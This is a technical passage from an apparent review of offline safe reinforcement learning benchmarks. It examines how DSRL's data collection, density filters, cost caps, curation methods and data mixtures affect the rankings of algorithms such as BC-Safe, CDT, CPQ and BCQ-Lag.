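Suppose eight trajectories occupy three cells. Five are cautious (low reward, low cost), two are reckless (high reward, high cost), and one has high reward and low cost. If the target is four trajectories, the filter keeps one from each cell, plus a fourth that is equally likely to be cautious or reckless. Cautious trajectories drop from five eighths of the data to a quarter or a half. A behaviour's share of the final dataset thus depends partly on how many cells it occupies, not only on how often the policies produced it.

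The extremes of the data determine the width of the cells. With a target of 2,000 trajectories, the grid has 45 divisions on each axis, so if costs run from 0 to 100, each cell covers about 2.2 units of cost. Adding one trajectory with a cost of 1,000 would widen each cell to about 22 units. Every trajectory that is safe at a threshold of 20 would then fall in the same column, so the filter would treat a cost of 0 the same as a cost of 20.

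By default, the buffer keeps 99,999 trajectories, so the filter would first act at 199,998. That is far more than any published dataset contains, and Liu and colleagues presumably set a much lower limit to save memory. The filter they ran after merging may also have followed a different rule. The function in FSRL returns exactly as many trajectories as requested, and 651 or 2,022 would be an odd number to choose. A fixed maximum per cell would produce sizes like these, as would a further round of deletions.

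The filter compares only total reward and total cost. Two trajectories with a reward of 15 and a cost of 20 count as near-duplicates even if one robot drove through a single large hazard and the other clipped many small ones. In the 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues call the removed trajectories redundant. In the 2024 journal version, they concede that some might not be, but argue that the trajectories that remain are diverse enough to solve the intended problems.

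After downloading a dataset, a user can apply three more filters, all optional according to DSRL's README. One thins the data, another deletes the trajectories in a chosen region of the plot, and the third relabels some high-cost trajectories as having low cost and high reward. None of these can restore what the density filter removed. Testing a different density filter properly requires retraining the source policies, but this need not take much computation. According to FSRL's README, most of its algorithms solve one of the car-circling tasks in ten minutes on four processor cores.

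### Rule-based drivers and round maximum costs

The main text of the paper describes one pipeline for all tasks, but an appendix shows that the trajectories in the nine driving datasets come from the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Liu and colleagues varied the model's parameters to make the drivers more or less aggressive. Cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Each driving dataset has exactly 1,000 trajectories, but the paper gives neither the parameter values nor the number of drivers at each level of aggressiveness.

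The paper also lists the maximum cost in each dataset. All 29 robot tasks have maxima that are multiples of 10, from 40 for CarRun to 400 for CarCircle2. The driving maxima are 85 on easy and hard roads and 50 on medium ones, whether traffic is sparse, average or dense. Such round and repeated values would be very unlikely if the data were uncapped.

The listed maxima may be round numbers because trajectory costs were capped. FSRL's buffer has a setting that discards any trajectory whose total cost exceeds a chosen value. The default is infinity, meaning no cap, and the buffer code does not contain the values used for DSRL. Liu and colleagues may instead have rounded the maxima when they wrote the table, but consistent rounding fits the numbers poorly. Twenty of the 21 Safety-Gymnasium maxima are multiples of 50, which rounding to the nearest 10 would rarely produce, and the other is 120,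 which rounding to the nearest 50 could not produce. Limits chosen by hand for each task seem more likely, but this is an inference. A single trajectory in the downloaded data with a cost above the maximum listed for its task would show that the number is not a cap.

A cap can change what the benchmark compares. On CarRun, the maximum of 40 equals the highest of the three thresholds that DSRL uses for scoring. If the listed maximum is accurate, every CarRun trajectory is safe at that threshold, so BC-Safe trains on the same data as BC-All.

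The table below lists the choices described so far. "Paper" means the DSRL paper, and "code" means the FSRL package.

| Choice | Published value | Reasonable alternatives | Where documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source algorithms | Seven available, shares unknown | Equal shares, or one constrained and one unconstrained algorithm | Paper and code list the algorithms, neither gives shares |
| Training thresholds | Gradually rising or falling | Several fixed thresholds | Paper, without values |
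| Exploration noise | Standard deviation of at least e⁻² | A lower minimum, or recording without noise | Paper's appendix |
| Recording period | During training | Only late training, or only finished policies | Code, without start or end |
| Filter during collection | Grid, DSRL's settings unknown | Random replacement, or no filter | Paper gives the purpose, code the rule and defaults |
| Random draws in the filter | Unknown | Any other random seed | Code shows the draws but sets no seed |
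| Filter after merging | Removes crowded trajectories | A fixed maximum per cell, or no filter | Paper, without settings |
| Cost cap | Possibly 40 to 400 by task | No cap, or a fixed multiple of the threshold | Paper lists maxima, code allows a cap |
| Dataset size | 651 to 5,728 trajectories | Equal sizes | Paper's appendix |
| Driving policies | Rule-based, varied aggressiveness | Trained policies, or human drivers | Paper's appendix, without parameters |
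| Optional filters | Off unless the user applies them | Thinning, deleting a region, relabelling | Paper and DSRL's README |

Even two options for each of the eleven choices would give 2,048 versions of the dataset, many of them poor tests of the same thing.

### Three kinds of choice

Steegen et al. and Simonsohn et al. restrict a multiverse to reasonable options but give little guidance on which options are equally reasonable. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts decisions into three types by what a researcher can justify before seeing the results.

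In a Type E decision, the options are equivalent. They address the same question, measure the same thing about equally well and give similar precision, so the choice among them is arbitrary. In a Type N decision, the options are known not to be equivalent. One may be a worse measure, leave much less data or estimate a different effect. In a Type U decision, there isn't enough evidence to call the options equivalent or to say which is better.

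Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate the difference with simulated data on 300 people. In the simulation, inflammation directly raises depression by 0.20 on a standardized scale, and four biological markers measure inflammation imperfectly. They first treated every option as equivalent, combining 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers into 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, only 27% of the estimates were significant, and some of the significant ones had the wrong sign. A reader would probably conclude that inflammation has no reliable effect.

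Del Giudice and Gangestad then kept only the options they could defend as equivalent, which were two combinations of markers and three rules for outliers. They remained uncertain whether to control for fatigue. Doing so distorts the estimate if inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, but it is appropriate for estimating the direct effect if inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression. The data could not distinguish the two, so they ran six specifications under each. Without the control for fatigue, all six estimates were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16. With it, they were between −0.04 and 0.01, and none was significant.

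The first account generated the data, but its estimates are below 0.20 because the markers are imperfect. Real researchers would not know which account is true, so they would have two conflicting answers. But they would know that the conflict comes from fatigue and not from the outlier rules, which they could not learn from the median of 0.01 alone.

This sorting gives researchers a new way to cheat, by labelling inconvenient options as not equivalent. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must publish evidence or theory for each label, which at least lets others criticise the judgement.

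### Sorting the DSRL choices

In the simulation, the target was a single effect with a known value. A benchmark has no single true ranking, so its makers need to state the question before anyone can say which datasets are equivalent. Liu and colleagues want trajectories that cover a wide area of the cost-reward plot. Given that goal, the choices can be roughly classified as follows.

The random seeds used in the density filter and in training the source policies are interchangeable, since there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. Small changes to the grid, such as using 50 divisions per axis instead of 45, are probably interchangeable too. Keeping a random trajectory from each cell is probably also interchangeable with keeping the newest, but only if recording covers a short stretch of training. Over a long stretch, keeping the newest would favour better-trained policies.

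Most of the optional filters change what the benchmark tests. Deleting the most rewarding low-cost trajectories tests whether an algorithm can avoid being drawn to unsafe ones, and relabelling unsafe trajectories tests how well it copes with bad records. Both are useful stress tests but poor substitutes for the standard dataset. Thinning the data to a tenth tests how an algorithm performs when data are scarce. Replacing rule-based drivers with human ones would test how well it learns from people. Removing the density filter altogether would also change the test, because the data would then reflect how often the policies behaved in each way. That test is reasonable for someone who plans to learn from a company's existing logs, but it is not the one DSRL was designed to provide.

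The exploration noise, the recording period, the cost cap and the shares of the source algorithms are uncertain. Two mixtures could cover the plot equally well but contain quite different actions. Replication studies have measured how some filters and source policies affect scores, but only for some algorithms and tasks.

An analyst can check whether options are equivalent without looking at the ranking. Del Giudice and Gangestad judged their weakest marker by its correlation with the other markers and with a related gene measure, not with depression. They also checked that the three outlier rules left samples of similar size, from 283 to 289 people. For a dataset, the analyst could compare the number of trajectories, the share below each threshold and the highest safe reward before training any algorithm. Using the rankings for this check would defeat its purpose, because it would remove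 the specifications that disagree with the published result.

### Why only interchangeable choices measure fragility

Suppose an analyst builds the standard dataset with five filter seeds, and algorithm A comes first with three of them and B with two. All five datasets address the same question, so the published winner depends on an arbitrary choice of seed.

Now suppose A comes first with all five seeds. The analyst then deletes the most rewarding safe trajectories from each of the five datasets, and B comes first every time. The winner depends on whether the data include those trajectories and not on the seed, so anyone who knows which kind of data they have can choose the better algorithm. Pooling the ten specifications hides this pattern because it gives each algorithm a winner share of 50%.

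Pooling can also hide how fragile a ranking is. Adding many thinned datasets on which A wins easily would raise A's winner share without making the standard ranking more stable.

Each multiverse should therefore address one question and include only interchangeable options. When it is unclear whether options are interchangeable, the analyst can run a separate multiverse for each, as in the fatigue example. If A wins under both a low and a high noise setting, it wins however the analyst classifies noise. If the winner changes, the noise setting matters, but the analyst still doesn't know whether the ranking is fragile or the two datasets address different questions. Publishing the source policy, training threshold and noise level for each trajectory would help to settle that.

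## Filtering rules and their measured effects

Testing DSRL's three optional filters requires no new data, and Liu and colleagues tested them when they published the benchmark. They report the results as averages over many tasks, which reveal little about rankings. *Certified Safety Curation* tests other filters on DSRL data and gives scores for each task, so a reader can work out some of the ranks. Both sets of experiments start from the published datasets, so neither shows what effect a different density filter would have had.

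### Thinning, discarding and relabelling

The thinning filter keeps a chosen percentage of a dataset's trajectories. Liu and colleagues also call this a density filter, but it is meant to make data scarce, while the density filter they used during collection evens out coverage of the cost-reward plot. Most algorithms had lower costs when they trained on more data. The amount of data strongly affected the costs of BCQ-Lag and CPQ but had little effect on CDT's, probably because BCQ-Lag and CPQ must estimate future costs, which is harder with fewer examples, while CDT only predicts recorded actions.

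With the discarding filter, Liu and colleagues tried deleting two rectangles of the cost-reward plot:

- The "tempting" dataset lacks trajectories in the top half for reward and the bottom half for cost. The high rewards that remain all come with high costs.
- The "low-reward" dataset lacks trajectories in the top half for reward and the top half for cost. The risky but profitable behaviour is gone.

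On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, training on the tempting data usually led to high rewards and high costs. The low-reward data tended to make the algorithms safer.

The paper gives the cuts as percentages (50% to 100% of reward, and 0% to 50% or 50% to 100% of cost) without saying whether these are shares of the range or of the trajectories. If they are shares of the range, the low-reward filter hardly affects BC-Safe. On AntCircle, for example, costs run up to 200, so the filter deletes only trajectories with costs above 100, and BC-Safe never trains on any with costs above 40. Assuming that costs start at zero, BC-Safe's training data stay the same in 83 of the 87 combinations of robot task and threshold. The tempting filter, by contrast, removes BC-Safe's most rewarding examples. BC-Safe could therefore move up or down the ranking depending on which filter is applied, even though both delete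 high-reward trajectories.

The relabelling filter imitates faulty or lucky records by changing the recorded totals of the high-cost trajectories it picks, while leaving their actions unchanged. Liu and colleagues relabelled 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of these trajectories. Several algorithms got much worse, and they single out CPQ on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where its reward fell substantially and its cost rose. The 2023 preprint plots this experiment twice, and Liu and colleagues describe the appendix plot as a correction of the one in the main text, so the appendix plot is the one to use.

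Relabelling the same percentage of data can affect two algorithms very differently. BC-All ignores rewards and costs, so relabelling cannot affect it, and any change in its scores must come from chance. BC-Safe depends entirely on the cost labels. Suppose a dataset has 200 safe and 800 unsafe trajectories. Relabelling 10% of the unsafe trajectories as safe adds 80 to BC-Safe's training set, which is then 29% unsafe.

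### Why suite averages say little about ranks

The plots for all three filters show each algorithm's reward and cost, averaged separately over the Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They show whether these averages rise or fall as the filter gets stronger and which algorithms' averages change most, but not whether the ranking of algorithms changed on any particular task.

Liu and colleagues do give the unfiltered results task by task, and these show how much variation between tasks an average can hide. On the Safety-Gymnasium average, CDT narrowly exceeds the limit and ranks below BC-Safe. But when the two are ranked on each of the 21 tasks by the rule that puts safe agents first, CDT ranks higher on eight, BC-Safe on twelve, and they tie on one. A filter could reverse several of these task rankings, some in favor of each method, and leave the averages almost unchanged.

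A single task can also substantially raise a method's average cost. BCQ-Lag's average cost on these tasks is 3.29, and its cost of 18.21 on HalfCheetahVelocity contributes 0.87 to that average. A filter that fixed this one failure would make BCQ-Lag look much safer on average without changing its rank on any other task.

The experiments therefore show that filters change scores by different amounts for different algorithms. A multiverse analysis is meant to detect this kind of interaction, but the reported results don't yet show whether it changes the rankings. Publishing the filtered results for each task would show this without any new training.

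### BC-Safe as a filter

BC-All and BC-Safe use the same learning algorithm, so the difference between their results is the effect of filtering the training data. The threshold κ affects both BC-Safe's training data and its score. Raising κ from 10 to 40 adds trajectories with costs between 10 and 40, which are often more rewarding as well as riskier, and divides the policy's cost by a larger number. BC-All's data stay the same, so only its score changes. DSRL's result for BC-Safe on each task is an average over policies trained on three datasets, one for each threshold.

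This filter does change ranks. The table below compares the two methods on all 38 tasks, using the averages that Liu and colleagues published.

| Safety of the two methods | Tasks | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Only BC-Safe is safe | 24 | BC-Safe on all 24 |
| Both are safe | 7 | BC-All on all 7, with more reward |
| Neither is safe | 7 | BC-Safe on 6, BC-All on 1 |

The filter changes the safety verdict on 24 tasks and improves the rank on 30. On the seven tasks where BC-All is already safe, filtering only lowers reward. The last exception is a driving task with hard roads and sparse traffic, where BC-Safe's normalized cost is 3.25 and BC-All's is 1.80.

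BC-Safe can be unsafe even though every trajectory it copies is within the threshold. One reason is that a small copying error can take a robot into situations that the safe data do not cover. Another is that some of those trajectories were safe only by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that in the Goal tasks, the random layout sometimes leaves a clear path between the robot and its target. An unsafe policy then finishes with no cost, and a filter on total cost keeps the episode.

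### Selecting trajectories with comparisons and 200 labels

BC-Safe requires the cost of every trajectory. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Adam Haroon and Cody Fleming consider the case where nobody can write down a cost function, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and occasionally judge whether a whole episode exceeded the threshold. They generated both kinds of judgement from DSRL's recorded costs, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with human judges.

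The method works as follows:

1. Train a small neural network to give every state s a safety value V(s), using 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. Each label says which clip is safer but not by how much.
2. Score each trajectory by the average value of its states.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random and label each one as within the threshold or over it.
4. Take the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores and use the labels to test whether more than a quarter of them are unsafe. If the test rules this out, try the top 20%, and continue in steps of five percentage points up to 70%. Stop at the first failure and keep the last selection that passed.
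5. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on that selection.

In the first step, training adjusts V so that the following probability is high for the clips labelled as safer:

$$P(A\text{ is safer than }B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\sum_{s\in B}V(s)-\sum_{s\in A}V(s)\right)}$$

The labels depend only on sums over clips, so many different values for individual states fit them equally well. Averaging over a whole trajectory cancels much of this uncertainty.

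About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%, so the test has little data. With the 28 on PointGoal1, the test passes only if three or fewer are unsafe. A selection that passes is called "certified". The procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. If even the top 15% fails, the method uses a cautiously small share of the highest-scoring trajectories and reports them as uncertified.

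Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The cost threshold was 20 for the five velocity tasks, in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, and 25 for the ten Goal, Button and Circle tasks. Its policies and BC-Safe's stayed within the threshold on the same 12 tasks and exceeded it on the other three (Swimmer, PointButton2 and PointCircle2).

Only four of the 15 selections were certified, so eight of the 12 successes came from the uncertified fallback. Which tasks are certified also depends on which 200 trajectories are sampled. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw thousands of times, PointGoal1 passed 65% of the time, Walker2d 49%, CarGoal1 33% and HalfCheetah 24%. The 10% guarantee covers all draws, including those that end without a certificate. Of the HalfCheetah selections that passed, a fifth were more than a quarter unsafe.

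### One algorithm under eight filters

Haroon and Fleming also trained behaviour cloning policies on several other selections from the same data. The table shows how many of these were within the threshold.

| Training data for behaviour cloning | Safe tasks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| All trajectories (BC-All) | 2 |
| Random trajectories | 1 |
| Trajectories with the highest rewards | 0 |
| Trajectories with the lowest rewards | 8 |
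| Safe segments (BC-Safe-Seg) | 2 |
| Safe trajectories (BC-Safe) | 12 |
| Highest safety scores, with the cut-off set by 200 labels | 12 |
| Highest scores from a classifier trained on 200 labels | 11 |

The random selections and both reward-based selections each contain as many trajectories as there are safe trajectories in the dataset, so the size of BC-Safe's training set does not explain its success.

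BC-Safe-Seg has the same complete cost information as BC-Safe and differs only in keeping safe segments from any trajectory, instead of keeping or rejecting whole trajectories. Its cost on PointCircle1 was 180, compared with 5 for BC-Safe. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding a hazard takes many coordinated steps, which cutting up the trajectories breaks apart. A robot that drives straight at a hazard has no cost until it enters, so a segment filter may keep the approach and delete only the collision, which would teach the policy to approach hazards at speed.

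This result matters when building a multiverse because "train only on safe data" can naturally mean filtering by trajectory or by segment, though it sounds like a single choice. Filtering by trajectory gives 12 safe tasks, while filtering by segment gives 2.

A policy trained on low-cost data can still have a high cost. On HalfCheetah, the trajectories in the lowest-reward selection had an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the full dataset, but the policy trained on them had a cost of 109. Haroon and Fleming attribute this to incoherent behaviour in the low-reward trajectories, which a policy cannot copy reliably.

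The comparisons between clips do not seem essential, since a classifier trained on the 200 labels alone did nearly as well (last row of the table). With 50, 100 and 400 labels, it was safe on 11, 12 and 13 tasks respectively, though not always the same ones. However, training on comparisons leaves all 200 labels available to check the selection.

### CDT before and after filtering

CDT lets the user set a target cost, so in principle a lower target could make it safer without changing the data. Haroon and Fleming trained it on the full datasets and tried targets from the threshold down to a fifth of it. This worked on all five velocity tasks and both Circle tasks. On the eight Goal and Button tasks, CDT exceeded the threshold at every target. On CarGoal1, cutting the target from 25 to 5 raised the cost from 38 to 41.

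They then retrained CDT on certified selections. Of the eight tasks on which CDT had always failed, only CarGoal1 and PointGoal1 had a certified selection. CDT became safe on both, and its cost fell from 37 to 7 on CarGoal1 and from 37 to 5 on PointGoal1. They tried three selections, with three training seeds each, on each of the four certified tasks, including two velocity tasks where CDT was already safe. All 36 runs were within the threshold.

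For the filtered version, Haroon and Fleming also switched off the step in which CDT adds artificial training examples, because CDT cannot add them to filtered data. When they switched this step off on the full data too, the costs rose to 52 and 47, so the filter must be responsible for the improvement.

For these two tasks, whether CDT counts as safe depends on the data filter, and no setting of its cost target has the same effect. CDT would count as unsafe in a benchmark with only the full CarGoal1 dataset and as safe in one with only the certified selection.

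However, a change of verdict does not necessarily change a method's rank. Haroon and Fleming also trained contrastive preference learning (CPL), which learns a policy directly from comparisons between clips. The table gives reward and cost on CarGoal1 for three methods, with rankings derived from the rule that puts safe agents first. A cost above 25 counts as unsafe. The middle three rows come from a looser version of the filter, which allows up to 40% of the selection to be unsafe.

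| Training data | CDT reward, cost | CPL reward, cost | Cloning reward, cost | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter, 18% unsafe | 7.5, 6.8 | 9.5, 6.8 | 8.5, 8.4 | CPL, cloning, CDT |
| Loose filter, 29% unsafe | 14.6, 17.5 | 11.8, 13.8 | 9.4, 9.5 | CDT, CPL, cloning |
| Loose filter, 32% unsafe | 15.5, 18.9 | 11.7, 10.8 | 9.8, 8.7 | CDT, CPL, cloning |
| Loose filter, 36% unsafe | 23.2, 36.2 | 13.4, 14.1 | 10.5, 8.7 | CPL, cloning, CDT |
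| Full dataset | 26.1, 36.9 | 18.3, 24.0 | 15.6, 22.4 | CPL, cloning, CDT |

CDT ranks last on the full dataset because it is unsafe. It also ranks last under the strict filter, where it is safe but loses 71% of its reward. Switching directly from the full dataset to the strict filter changes CDT's safety verdict but not the ranking order. However, the order in the first row is uncertain because the rewards are close together, the cloning figure averages over slightly different selections, and CDT earned more than CPL on another strict selection.

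The loose filter gives the clearest change of rank. Its three selections use the same rule and safety scores, and differ only in the cut-off, which depends on the random sample of 200 labelled trajectories. Although these samples are as interchangeable as random seeds, CDT comes first with two of the selections and last with the third. Kendall's τ between the two orders is −0.33. CDT's cost also changes, from 18.9 to 36.2, by more than the uncertainty that Haroon and Fleming report for either figure, although each figure is based on only three seeds.

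Their explanation is that cloning imitates the average of its data, so a minority of unsafe trajectories has little influence. CDT is given a high target reward, and the trajectories that best match this target are often the unsafe ones. Across the eight tasks with loose selections, cloning was safe on 22 of the 24 selections, CPL on 17 and CDT on 14. On PointGoal1, one loose selection gave CDT a cost of 42, higher than its 37 without a filter.

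These results don't measure how fragile DSRL's own ranking is. Haroon and Fleming deliberately filter out unsafe trajectories, which changes what the benchmark tests. A dataset curated for safety tests how well an algorithm learns from mostly good examples, while the standard dataset tests whether it can tell good examples from bad. If CDT passes the first test and fails the second, both results can be correct. It is also unclear how often filtering would make CDT safe on the six Goal and Button tasks without a strict certificate. With the loose filter, CDT was safe on only one of three selections for PointGoal2, and in one set of runs it exceeded the threshold on all three for CarGoal2.

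### Where filtering fails or is unnecessary

A policy cloned from mostly safe data can still be unsafe. Only 14.5% of the Swimmer selection was unsafe, but policies cloned from it had an average cost of 59, against a threshold of 20, and their costs varied greatly between seeds. A larger selection based on the same scores gave a cost of 15, so the cautious fallback probably removed data the policy needed. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Haroon and Fleming found that the unsafe share explained 41% of the variation in the cloned policies' costs across 235 selections.

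Filtering can also achieve safety by producing a policy that does very little. On DroneRun, one of five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks that Haroon and Fleming used as a further test, filtering reduced the cost of cloning from 37 to 0 but also cut the reward from 383 to 42. CDT trained on the full dataset had a reward of 402 at a cost of 3, well within the threshold of 10. These two policies would score equally if only safe tasks were counted.

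On CarRun, behavior cloning on the full dataset was already safe, with a cost below 1, while CDT had a cost of 12 against a threshold of 10, so the data were not the problem. Retraining CDT on a certified selection that was only 5% unsafe gave costs of 0, 7 and 11 for the three seeds. Haroon and Fleming count this as a failure because one seed exceeded the threshold, but DSRL averages over seeds, and the average of 6 would count as safe. Setting CDT's cost target to 2 was the better remedy here, as it reduced the cost on the full dataset to 8 with almost no loss of reward.

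## Data mixtures and source policies

The source policies determine which behaviours a dataset can contain, because filters only remove trajectories. The data mixture determines how common each behaviour is. Both affect rankings because an offline algorithm's estimates are reliable only near recorded behaviour, and algorithms differ in how they stay near it.

A data mixture can suit one algorithm's assumptions and violate another's. Behaviour cloning reproduces actions at the frequencies found in the dataset. Suppose a dataset mixes trajectories from a cautious policy with an average cost of 10 and a reckless one with an average cost of 60. If cloning reproduced the two in proportion, its average cost would be 20 with 80% cautious trajectories and 35 with 50%, which would take it from safe to unsafe at a threshold of 30. An algorithm that only has to stay among recorded actions could follow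 the cautious policy with either mixture, provided it can identify which actions are costly.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents for *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, mostly to find out how much offline algorithms depend on reward labels. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several benchmark datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards did better than the policies that collected the data. A few beat agents trained on the true rewards.

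The explanation has two parts. The first is pessimism: many offline algorithms assign low values to actions that lead outside the data, since they cannot check what happens there. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

$$\text{maximize } V_{\tilde r}(\pi)\ \text{ subject to }\ V_{c_\mu}(\pi)\le 0,\qquad c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the data never contain } (s,a)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

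Here $V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total of the reward labels, right or wrong, and $V_{c_\mu}(\pi)$ is its expected total of the hidden cost $c_\mu$. The policy maximizes the labeled reward while staying within the data. Li and colleagues call the incentive to stay within the data a survival instinct.

The second part is a bias in the data. In the hopper task, a one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, and the episode ends if it falls. Recordings of bad behaviour are therefore short, and an agent can remain among the recorded states for long only by staying upright. Li and colleagues also deleted the falls from the data with wrong rewards, because otherwise falling would count as recorded behaviour. In the halfcheetah task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the data lack this bias, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning.

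The hopper results also let us compare two mixtures. The "medium" dataset comes from one partly trained policy, and its episodes last 457 steps on average. "Medium-replay" contains recordings from many stages of training, with an average episode length of 197 steps. The table shows how many steps the trained policies survived, out of 1,000.

| Algorithm | Medium, true reward | Medium, zero reward | Medium-replay, true reward | Medium-replay, zero reward |
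|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 808 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 |
| PSPI | 907 | 898 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decision transformer | 630 | 641 | 935 | 742 |
| CQL | 851 | 595 | 802 | 25 |
| IQL | 571 | 539 | 599 | 223 |
| Behaviour cloning | 541 | 541 | 345 | 345 |

ATAC and PSPI are the two algorithms with proven pessimism, and the decision transformer is the version of CDT without costs. Ranked by survival with the true reward, the order of the five offline algorithms on the medium data is PSPI, CQL, ATAC, decision transformer, IQL. On medium-replay, ATAC and PSPI tie for first, followed by the decision transformer, CQL and IQL. Kendall's τ-b between the two orders is 0.53. The most reliable reversal is between CQL and the decision transformer, whose gap exceeds three standard errors on both datasets. CQL's lead over ATAC on the medium data is only about one standard error. Survival is close to safety,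 but it is not the benchmark's own score. The datasets also differ in size, so the source policies may not be the only cause of the changes in rank.

Most of the collapse in the last column comes from deleting the falls. When Li and colleagues deleted only the falls and kept the true reward, CQL lasted 116 steps on medium-replay and IQL lasted 101. The column therefore doesn't show that CQL and IQL depend heavily on correct rewards when the data are diverse.

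### Crediting the algorithm or the data

ATAC survives longer on the medium data with zero reward than with the true one. Its long episodes there are poor evidence that it is good at maximizing reward. Li and colleagues warn that a bias of this kind can give some algorithms a hidden advantage in a benchmark, and they recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as well. They summarize the results in a score for the dataset:

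$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best achievable return, and the other three terms are the true returns of three agents, each trained on a different wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the score is 5. If the worst gets 20, it is 1.25. A high score means that the data lead agents to good returns even when the reward is wrong. The score also depends on the training algorithm. Li and colleagues used ATAC for the 15 datasets from D4RL, a general offline benchmark that includes hopper.

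The wrong-reward agents received a little information about the true reward. For each dataset and type of reward, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism from up to four settings, based on true performance in the simulator. They did not tune the decision transformer. Choosing among so few settings could not teach a robot to hop, but it could have made the results look somewhat better.

The same reasoning applies to safety. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, a pessimistic algorithm should be safe without cost labels. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 DSRL datasets by deleting every step with a cost and training ATAC and PSPI on the rest. ATAC was safe on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6. Excluding the two cloning baselines, the best DSRL algorithm for each task was safe on 7.

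That is a strong result for algorithms with no safety mechanism, although five of ATAC's nine successes had normalized costs between 0.94 and 1.00. By comparison, *Certified Safety Curation* found cloning on safe segments to be safe on only 2 of 15 tasks. Pessimistic algorithms probably do better because they look ahead and avoid actions that later lead outside the data, while cloning only copies the next action. But looking ahead did not help on the four Circle tasks, where both algorithms had costs of 2.4 to 6 times the limit.

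This experiment provides scores but no second ranking, because DSRL's algorithms were trained on the full data and only ATAC and PSPI were trained on the reduced data. Measuring how much of each DSRL algorithm's performance comes from its data would require training all seven with zeros or random numbers in place of the costs. BC-All already gives part of the answer, since it never uses the labels.

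### Mismatch between the data and the best safe policy

The survival instinct helps when staying near the data is safe. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) study what happens when it isn't. They call a source policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best safe policy, which it can do only by exceeding the cost threshold, and conservative if it has less reward and less cost than that policy. Many offline algorithms penalize departures from the recorded behaviour, so tempting data push them towards unsafe behaviour and conservative data towards excessive caution. Yao and colleagues call this the safe dataset mismatch.

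They also bound the resulting error in cost:

$$|V_c(\pi)-V_c(\pi^*)|\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{TV}(d_D,d^*)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi^*(\cdot|s))\big]\Big)$$

The left side is the difference in expected cost between the learned policy π and the best safe policy π*. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The first distance compares the states in the data with those that π* visits, and the second compares the two policies' actions. $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. The bound is qualitatively right but loose. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the factor multiplying the distances is 200, while no policy's discounted cost can exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if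 the two distances add up to less than one half.

Yao and colleagues made four versions of the Bullet-Safety-Gym data: full, tempting (few safe trajectories), conservative (no high-reward ones) and hybrid (few with medium reward and cost). They give numbers only for the tempting version, on six tasks with a threshold of 20. Behaviour cloning, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag were unsafe on all six tasks, while CPQ and COptiDICE were each safe on two and CDT on one.

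OASIS changes the training data by using a diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing noise, to produce short sequences of states with a chosen reward and cost. A second model fills in the actions, and BCQ-Lag then trains on the generated data. With this data, BCQ-Lag went from unsafe on all six tasks to safe on all six. It also had the highest reward among safe methods on every task except CarRun, where CDT had the highest. Becoming safe on DroneRun lowered BCQ-Lag's normalized reward from 0.76 to 0.13. With data from a simpler generator, BCQ-Lag was safe only on CarRun. No other algorithm was trained on the OASIS data, so the experiment doesn't show how the algorithms would rank on it.

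Yao and colleagues plot the results for the other three versions on two tasks but do not give the numbers. They also set different cost thresholds for different versions, so even exact values would not separate the effect of the data from that of the threshold.

Two of the tasks do appear with full data in *Certified Safety Curation*. The table converts the OASIS results back to costs per episode.

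| Task | Algorithm | Cost with full data | Cost with tempting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | Behaviour cloning | Below 1 | 30 |
| CarRun | CDT | 12 | 13 |
| DroneRun | Behaviour cloning | 37 | 70 |
| DroneRun | CDT | 3 | 151 |

Cloning has a lower cost than CDT on the full CarRun data but a higher cost on the tempting data, and the reverse is true on DroneRun. The two studies used different thresholds (10 for the full data and 20 for the tempting data), and CDT's target cost may have differed too. These differences could matter on CarRun, where cloning's cost with tempting data also varied widely between seeds, but they are unlikely to explain a rise in cost from 3 to 151. The DroneRun results at least fit Haroon and Fleming's explanation that a high target reward draws CDT towards unsafe trajectories.

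Yao and colleagues also tried reweighting, which makes training use some recorded trajectories more often than others. This worked on data with full coverage but not on tempting data, where the necessary trajectories were missing and reweighting could not add them.

### What safe imitation methods assume about a mixture

In safe imitation learning, the algorithm gets no reward or cost labels. It gets a small set of "non-preferred" trajectories, which are rewarding but unsafe, and a large unlabelled set, so it has to assume something about what the unlabelled set contains.

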